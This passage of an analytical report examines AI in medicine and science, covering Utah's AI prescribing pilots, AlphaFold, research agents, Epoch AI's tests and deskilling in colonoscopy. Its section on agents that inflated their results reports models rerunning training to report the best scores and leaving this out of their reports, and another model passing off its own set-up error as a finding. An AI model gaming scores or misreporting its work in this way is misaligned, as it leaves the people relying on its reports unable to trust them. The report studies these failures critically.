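Supporters of delegation argue that the realistic alternative to an AI's decision is often no decision. Utah had 14 per cent fewer primary care physicians per person in 2024 than in 2020, according to preliminary figures from OPLR, a state office that reviews professional licensing. A new patient there may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the software can renew a medicine in minutes. A patient whose blood pressure pills run out during the wait is also at risk, and a fair comparison has to include that harm.

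Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed. The figure is a poor guide to what faster renewals would achieve, because patients stop taking medicines for many reasons. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from trouble getting a prescription filled. Even that share includes people who cannot afford the drug.

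Consistency is perhaps a better argument. The software runs the same checks on every patient and logs each decision, which a tired clinician with a long queue may not do. But if it does not check for a dangerous drug interaction, it will miss that interaction in every patient taking those drugs, whereas one careless doctor affects only her own patients. The logs should make such an error easier to find and correct once someone suspects it.

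In a *JAMA* article that Owens describes, former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030 and warn that keeping a person involved in decisions may make results worse. The trials of language models as advisers offer some support for this warning, but mostly for diagnosis in written cases. AI prescribing for patients over months is harder to judge, and the Utah pilots have not yet tested it without doctors.

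### Whether accountability depends on accuracy

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes taking doctors out of patient care. In their August 2026 framework, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society accept that technology will change individual tasks but say physicians will remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) in January that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.

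Whyte's reply to the *JAMA* article allows more autonomy than the slogan "human in the loop" suggests. He told Owens that he did not think simply performing a diagnostic test was the practice of medicine. If he is right, software that only screens retinas, unlike software that prescribes, need not take over any of the responsibilities that the AMA wants to protect.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that AI cannot take over accountability for treatment decisions, however accurate it becomes. UVA Research News summarises their commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or surpass doctors at some diagnosis, but say that choosing a treatment also means deciding which risks a particular patient should take. Guidelines come from studies of patients who may be healthier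 or want different things, so a good doctor sometimes departs from the technically correct answer, and someone must answer for that. They say this accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out.

If an AI chose treatments better than doctors do, judged both by patients' health and by what the patients wanted, part of the argument would fail. Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". If they mean that she weighs them better, such an AI would be evidence against the claim. An AI that knew a patient's circumstances and aims could also depart from a guideline when there was good reason to.

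Greater accuracy would not undermine the claim that someone must answer for the decision, because software cannot lose a licence or explain itself to a grieving family as someone who took the risk. But that does not mean a doctor has to decide each case. A company could compensate patients, and a regulator could withdraw its product. Parsons and Rodman want a more personal kind of accountability, and whether patients need it is a question of values that accuracy cannot settle.

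When a model is very good, a doctor's review can make decisions less accurate. Some patients will then get worse treatment so that a doctor can be accountable for it. Anyone who believes doctors must decide no matter how accurate AI becomes has to accept this, even if the difference in treatment grows large.

The argument is also stronger for some tasks than for others. A mammogram either shows a cancer or does not, although people still have to set the threshold. When a prescription is renewed, the first prescriber has already weighed the risks, and the remaining task is to check whether anything has changed. Nolla's software makes the first prescribing decision, but it chooses among mild treatments for a condition that is rarely dangerous.

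Doctronic's pilot keeps a doctor's name on the prescription. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets a doctor who works for the company be the named prescriber without dealing with the patient, and the state will not discipline that doctor for relying on the AI. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, the named prescriber may not have thought about the case at all before the patient collects the drug, and so would not own the decision by Parsons and Rodman's standard.

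## AlphaFold as a research tool

AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, has a much smaller role than the prescribing software in Utah. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and scientists choose which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions. Two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. Most studies of AlphaFold's effects examine this version.

### From a sequence to a shape

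A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does and which other molecules it can bind. Scientists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA. But finding its shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Fewer than one in a thousand known proteins have an experimental structure.

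AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's amino-acid sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably lie close together in the folded protein. Many such clues narrow down the possible shapes, so the program can often predict a protein's shape accurately even when scientists haven't solved the structure of any similar protein.

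AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scientists often treat predictions that score above 70 as comparable in accuracy to experimental results, according to Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. Each entry in AlphaFold's public database also includes an estimate of the error in the position of one part of the protein relative to another, as *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* describes. A biologist needs both measures, because AlphaFold may predict two halves of a protein well but join them at the wrong angle.

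The best evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, a contest that has run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their experimental positions, and the assessors treat a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

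In July 2021, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put 365,000 predicted protein structures online for free in the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. The database had more than 200 million a year later and now has over 260 million. Google DeepMind's *Impact stories* reports more than three million users in over 190 countries, though these figures don't measure how much the predictions have helped.

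### Testing a prediction in the laboratory

Scientists commonly use AlphaFold to speed up experiments. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is easier if they can start from a similar structure, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, someone had to have already solved the structure of a similar protein. Now scientists can start from a predicted structure, and *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which this worked after every available experimental structure had failed. They then correct the prediction against the X-ray data.

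Biologists can also use a prediction to decide what to test. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's group knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (Deneke, Blaha and colleagues, 2024), they and their collaborators used AlphaFold-Multimer, a version that predicts how proteins fit together. They paired four proteins involved in fertilisation with each of about 1,400 proteins from the testis, about 5,600 pairs in all.

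The program predicted that two of the four, Izumo1 and Spaca6, form a complex with Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to fertilisation. It also predicted that Bouncer binds to this complex. In laboratory tests, the researchers then found that zebrafish and mice need Tmem81 for fertilisation, that the three proteins interact in zebrafish sperm, and that the human versions interact in vitro.

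*Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse* reports an AlphaFold prediction of a complex of five proteins involved in the fusion of mammalian sperm and egg. The assessment published with the paper describes the method as solid but the experimental support for the interactions as incomplete. Such a prediction is much weaker evidence without experiments to support it.

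On Liu and Liu's scale, a database entry would be informational support (A0), since it contains no recommendation. The fertilisation screen was closer to advice (A1) because its scores helped the researchers choose a candidate. People still chose the question, the four starting proteins and the experiments, and judged whether the results confirmed the prediction. Systems that choose their own experiments take over some of those decisions.

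### What AlphaFold's users produced

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose papers built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, matching them on their earlier careers. The AlphaFold group submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Researchers who adopted other leading methods mostly had similar gains in publications.

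Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. A laboratory with more money or more ambitious plans may be more likely both to adopt AlphaFold and to solve more structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also inferred use from citations, which probably overstates how much some researchers relied on the program. Google DeepMind supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* states that the lab kept full control of the methods and the report.

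Hill and Stein found that the total number of new structures stayed almost flat, but AlphaFold could still have made its users much more productive. Papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for only 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024, according to Sun and colleagues. If these users would have solved a third fewer structures without it, AlphaFold would have raised the total by only about 7 per cent, which is easy to miss among other changes. The flat total does show that predictions have not replaced experiments so far. Hill and Stein caution that this may partly be because structural biologists prefer to continue the work they trained for.

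Hill and Stein avoid some of the selection problem by comparing proteins instead of scientists. AlphaFold's predictions added a lot of information about proteins that had no experimental structure, but little about those that already had one. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted the papers about each, leaving out papers that reported structures. Before AlphaFold's release, research on the two groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40 per cent in 2024 alone.

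This is better evidence that AlphaFold changed what scientists study, but AlphaFold may not explain the whole shift. If papers on unsolved proteins increased by 35 per cent, about a quarter of those published in 2024 were additional. Yet only about 2 per cent of all protein papers that year cited AlphaFold, and papers on unsolved proteins were only about 1.5 times as likely to cite it as papers on solved ones. Either most scientists who benefited from the predictions did not cite them, or something else contributed to the shift.

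Drug research has not shown the same change. Hill and Stein found no detectable rise in early tests of whether potential drugs bind to proteins with previously unsolved structures, although their estimates are imprecise and companies do not publish much of this work. A protein's structure is of limited use to a drug developer who does not know what the protein does or whether it causes disease. Finding that out takes experiments in cells and animals, which AlphaFold does not replace.

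### Where the predictions fail

Some stretches of a protein, known as disordered regions, have no fixed shape. AlphaFold still predicts one, usually with low confidence. A low score may therefore mean that the prediction is poor or that the region has no fixed shape, and a biologist may need an experiment to tell which.

Other proteins switch between several shapes as they work. AlphaFold 2 typically predicts one default shape, but a biologist may need to know the shape the protein takes when it binds a particular drug or sits in a cell membrane. Experimenters can recreate those conditions. A prediction that is accurate for one state may mislead someone studying another.

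Mutations are difficult for a related reason. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on patterns across related sequences, so changing one amino acid may hardly alter its prediction, even if the change would stop the real protein from folding. Biologists can instead give the predicted structure to separate programs that estimate a mutation's effects. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) mentions two, FoldX and Missense3D. It also reports that 631 of the AlphaFold Database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with the protein sequences in a June 2025 reference database, so a user may see an accurate prediction for an outdated sequence.

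Confident errors are harder to guard against, since a high confidence score gives researchers a reason to skip the experiment that would reveal the mistake. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones. They estimated, as Hill and Stein report, that about 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully wrong positions. An error far from the pocket where a drug should bind may not matter to a drug designer, but one in the pocket could ruin the design.

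### What newer systems have changed

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins bind small molecules. In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, an open model that predicts the structures of proteins and complexes. Biohub's models can also design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and some of these designs have worked in laboratory experiments.

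Design tools propose what to make as well as predicting what exists. People still set the target, but a larger share of the ideas they test may come from the software.

Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind has since dissolved the team, although the database and prediction server remain available. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that the company had largely achieved what it set out to do. But researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them.

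### Why protein structure suited AI

AlphaFold's developers had an unusually good problem to work on. Scientists had been depositing structures from their experiments in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish their results. This gave AlphaFold a large, standard set of examples to learn from. CASP supplied a blind test with an agreed score. Moult says DeepMind chose the problem partly because success or failure would be clear.

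Many research problems lack one or both of these advantages. Hospitals have millions of patient records, but no single agreed definition of sepsis to test a model against. Drug developers have no comparable archive that shows which proteins cause which diseases. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that a narrow tool can transform one step of research, but weaker evidence that such tools can deliver most of AI's benefits.

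### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

If AI works best where data are plentiful, scientists may crowd into those areas and neglect others. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than samples of other papers, and AI use clustered in areas with abundant data.

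Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science covers. But they compared two sets of papers and did not measure whether the whole range shrank over time. Even if AI papers are more alike than other papers, they make science narrower only if they displace work on other topics. Such displacement is plausible, since scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, and others may follow them. But the far smaller gain among AlphaFold's users suggests that this gap depends heavily on the tool and on who adopts it.

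Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tracked the diversity of topics in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Diversity stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics after chatbots appeared in late 2022. In computer science it had been falling since 2015. It also seemed to fall faster in biomedicine after 2022, but most of that decline disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases, such as those about licensing and authors' contributions. The study concerns language models, so it does not rule out narrowing caused by specialised tools.

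In structural biology, AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, encouraging experimental work on novel proteins. Sun and colleagues found that the share of experimental projects devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than it would have been had the earlier trend continued. Laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic, and other protein models were appearing, so AlphaFold may not explain the whole change.

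Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to where a tool most improves the chance of success. Suppose a scientist has an 80 per cent chance of solving a familiar protein's structure and a 20 per cent chance of solving an unfamiliar one, at the same cost, and the unfamiliar structure would be worth three times as much. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.6, so she chooses the familiar protein. A tool that raises the chances to 90 and 40 per cent makes the values 0.9 and 1.2, and she switches. A tool that helped only with familiar proteins would strengthen her original preference. Molecular replacement was such a tool when it required a similar structure that someone had already solved.

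AlphaFold therefore influences which proteins people study even though it does not choose them. Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among proteins with confident predictions and little change among the rest, so proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly may still be neglected.

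## AI agents that carry out research

AlphaFold does one step of a research project, and scientists do the rest. Developers have also built agents that do several steps in a row, such as reading papers, forming hypotheses, running analyses and writing up the results.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that these agents cover different parts of research. Google's AI co-scientist produces hypotheses but does not run or analyse experiments. Sakana's AI Scientist runs computer experiments and writes papers about them, but only in machine learning. Edison Scientific's Kosmos searches for discoveries in data that scientists have already collected, in fields from neuroscience to solar cells.

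### A Kosmos run from start to finish

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to separate agents, some of which write and run code to analyse the data while others search for and read papers. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, called a world model, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Each run ends with three or four reports that link every statement to the analysis or paper behind it.

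One run used data from an experiment on mice. Researchers had activated brain cells that regulate body temperature, which let the animals cool to about 22 °C. The cooled mice had smaller brain injuries than untreated mice. Mice that had the same cells activated but were kept warm did no better than untreated ones. The dataset gave the amounts of many small molecules in the brains of 17 mice across the three groups. The goal was to find chemical changes that might explain the protection.

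Kosmos checked that the groups were balanced, put the measurements on a logarithmic scale because they varied widely, and compared the groups. The largest changes were in the chemistry of nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. Levels of several ingredients used to make nucleotides had fallen, and levels of several finished nucleotides had risen.

A cell can build nucleotides from scratch or recycle parts of old ones, which takes less energy. Kosmos's literature agent found papers that describe recycling as a common response to cold and lack of oxygen. Kosmos then tested whether the cells were instead building more nucleotides from scratch. If they were, the finished nucleotides should have varied with the starting materials for that process. Kosmos found no strong relationship between the two and concluded that the cells were recycling.

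The researchers who ran the experiment had reached much the same conclusion but had not yet published it. Nine of the 15 molecules that Kosmos ranked highest were also in their top 15, and the estimated changes were almost identical. The numerical match is not very surprising, since both analyses used the same measurements, but Kosmos also arrived at the same explanation, which is more impressive.

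In its last step, however, Kosmos drew a conclusion that its data did not support. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset recorded amounts at a single moment, which cannot show how fast a cell makes something. Ruling out the alternative would take a new experiment that follows the molecules over time, and Kosmos cannot run one.

People therefore chose the question and designed the experiment, including the group of warm mice that made the comparison informative. Afterwards, they recognised what the data could not show. Nobody approved the steps in between. On Liu and Liu's scale, the individual analyses resemble bounded delegated action (A3), but the finished report is only advice (A1), so a mistake in it does little harm until someone acts on it.

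### How many of its statements were right

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, using their own analysis or literature search. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
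| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The interpretations were the least reliable, and they are usually what a scientist most wants from a report. If each one depended on one analysis and one claim from the literature, and Kosmos combined them without error, about 70 per cent would be right (0.855 × 0.821). The actual share was 58 per cent, which suggests that Kosmos also drew wrong conclusions from correct facts. With only 19 interpretations, though, the gap could be due to chance.

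About one statement in five was wrong, and a reader has to follow the links to find out which. Checking takes time, which matters for the claim that a run does months of work. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a run does 4.1 months of work, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. The academic groups who supplied the research problems gave a higher average, 6.1 months. Neither estimate subtracts the time people need to check the reports, and a good scientist might reach the same finding after reading far fewer than 1,500 papers.

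Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which reproduce findings that people had already made. They describe the other four as new. Experts corroborated all seven, so Kosmos can produce real findings, but highlighted successes are a poor guide to how often a run produces one.

### Choosing experiments

Kosmos works with existing data, but much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding which experiment to do next. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI research, where experiments run on computers, so an agent can do them without a laboratory.

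TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks in which the model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, writes the programs and reports the results, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

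The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the average expert.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be small or very large. The rate of progress depends even more on the measure. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

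Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, which TasteVal does not test because every researcher is given the problem. A similarly named benchmark, TASTE, comes closer to testing this. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, experienced AI safety researchers chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of research proposals. Other researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

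People do not agree especially well on this task either, and a proposal that experts like may still produce nothing useful. But the two benchmarks together suggest that models are better at investigating a problem than at judging which problems are worth investigating.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In mathematics, agents have completed a far larger project than any in TasteVal. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with a long argument that few people can follow in full. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof that a computer has checked from beginning to end.

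The proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote the proof as a team. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that they worked from 7 to 17 August, and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps.

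The agents shared a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements connected by Lean proofs. The agents split a large theorem into smaller ones and worked on many of them at once. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code, more than five times as much code as in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

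According to Anthropic, Prove2Me keeps each theorem's statement and a description in ordinary language in a separate file from the proof. An agent could therefore search for a theorem that another agent had proved and use it without reading the proof.

The agents' plan closely followed Wiles's proof, so people had already supplied the mathematical ideas. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said the result tells us nothing about mathematics, but everything about what formalisation can now do. He is right that the theorem was not in doubt, but the project is impressive evidence about autonomy because it shows that agents can complete an enormous piece of work when a program can check every part of it.

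### Why exact checks make autonomy easier

Suppose one in 100 of an agent's attempts at a problem succeeds. If a program can identify the successful attempt with certainty, the 99 failures waste only computing time. If a person needs two hours to judge each attempt, finding one success takes about 200 hours of review.

A quick but imperfect check is a poor substitute for a reliable one when few answers are correct. If 1 per cent of answers are correct, and the check accepts all of those and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, only about 17 per cent of the answers it accepts will be correct. Most sepsis alerts are false for the same reason, since few of the patients monitored have sepsis.

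Exact checks also stop errors from accumulating. If an agent proved each of 29,500 theorems with 99.9 per cent reliability and nobody checked them, the chance that all were correct would be less than one in a trillion. Lean finds a faulty proof before the finished work can depend on it, so dozens of agents can build on one another's work even if none of them is trustworthy.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A mathematician can confirm this quickly for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement is short. Checking a theorem about newly invented objects is harder, since a mistake in a definition could leave the agents with a valid proof of a statement nobody intended. People also have to decide whether a theorem is worth proving.

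Most sciences have nothing like Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs. No program can derive from axioms whether recycled nucleotides protect a cold brain, so scientists have to do an experiment, which takes time and may give an ambiguous answer.

### Agents that inflated their own results

Many research problems fall between these cases because a computer can give a method a numerical score, but the score does not prove that the method works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

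Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best scores. Because scores vary by chance, this makes a method look better than it is. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level. The models' working notes show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

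Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. Whatever the reason, anyone relying on the reports needs a person to check every result. Scoring was automatic, but the agents chose which runs to report. Fermat's agents had no similar way to make a bad proof look good.

The test used only one human paper for comparison, and both models have since had successors. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still failed to match its results. These models therefore seem to have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. This may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well in TasteVal, where another agent did the coding.

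### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human colleagues. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met all of its requirements.

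The missing part can matter more than the percentage suggests. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

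In November 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to review the output would not reliably fix these problems.

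No model passed any task, but this result understates what the models can do, because Epoch AI chose the tasks partly for their difficulty. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job. In November, two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. The tasks all come from one organisation, and other employers might have different standards.

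The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement, such as deciding what to leave out of a chart. Unfinished work can save time only if correcting it takes less effort than starting afresh.

### More ideas than scientists can test

If agents make ideas easy to produce while experiments remain slow, untested ideas should pile up. At least one developer, Google DeepMind, expects this to happen. Its paper *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. This is a forecast from a company that builds such agents, and the paper does not measure how many ideas scientists have left untested.

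A slow stage limits how much an agent can speed up a research project. Suppose a project takes four weeks of reading, planning and analysis and six weeks of laboratory work. An agent that does the first part ten times as fast reduces the total from ten weeks to 6.4, so the project is completed only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the agent took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

Human judgement becomes more valuable when there are more hypotheses to choose from. A laboratory that can test two hypotheses a month gains more from choosing the right two when it has 100 candidates than when it has ten. Fable 5 did poorly at this kind of choice on the TASTE benchmark. AI could also help with testing by designing experiments that settle a question with less work, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal.

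### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, but some of the most distinguished deny that more correct proofs are what mathematics needs. On 11 September 2026, Tao (2026) announced a declaration by himself and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

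The 25 Fields medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems. They object that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, understanding, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 2026). Mathematicians have usually solved famous problems by finding a new idea or method, which others then discuss and simplify until students can learn it from a textbook.

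A proxy of this kind works only while it is hard to achieve without the thing it stands for. When people could solve a famous problem only by understanding something new, the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress. AI companies now use such problems as benchmarks, and the medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. The medallists also complain that companies announce solutions before anyone has extracted the new ideas or credited earlier work.

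In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have not fully absorbed, and some proofs are too long for any one person to master. He sees a machine's proof as new material for people to interpret. He compares the change to satellite navigation, which made the old skill of finding longitude unnecessary.

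That comparison is weak because a sailor wants to know the ship's position and doesn't need to understand how satellite navigation works. The medallists argue that in mathematics, people want the understanding itself.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, gives a better reply. He agrees that understanding is the goal, but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems and not at the rest of mathematics. If a model can also explain why a theorem is true, or find a simpler proof, it can contribute to understanding directly. He adds that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they publish, so the profession was using results as a proxy for understanding well before AI companies did.

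Doğan's argument depends on abilities that researchers have measured much less than theorem-proving, partly because no program can check whether an explanation is illuminating. Even so, Doğan shows that the objection applies to how companies use AI and what they reward, not to AI mathematics as such. The objection is also weaker in medicine, where a drug that works is valuable even if nobody knows why.

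The medallists are also concerned about how people become mathematicians, and better explanations would not fully address this. Supervisors give students problems mainly to help them develop the abilities that research requires, and a student who gets the solution from an AI may never develop those abilities.

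## Loss of skill and attention in colonoscopy and coding

Experts who rely on a machine may lose skills they already have, which researchers call deskilling. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that a machine takes over the routine work that keeps its supervisors in practice and leaves them the cases it cannot handle, which are often the hardest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her point to AI in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that the more a system can do, the less ready its operator is to intervene when it matters most.

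Supervisors can miss things because they have lost skill or because they have stopped paying attention. Practice restores skill, but a tired or complacent supervisor needs fewer interruptions, more rest or a better reason to look. In colonoscopy, researchers have measured how a narrow AI tool affects doctors' unaided work. The evidence on agents comes mostly from software developers.

### Fewer growths found after the software arrived

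In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth, and the doctor decides what to do about it (A1 on Liu and Liu's scale). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with such software and 36.7 per cent without it.

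Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done with the software off. Four Polish centres had installed it in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while staff got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

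They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before the software was introduced (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

The endoscopists seem to have missed mostly the less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. Advanced adenomas and cancers are rare, though, so a modest fall in their detection could easily have gone unnoticed.

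### What else changed in Poland

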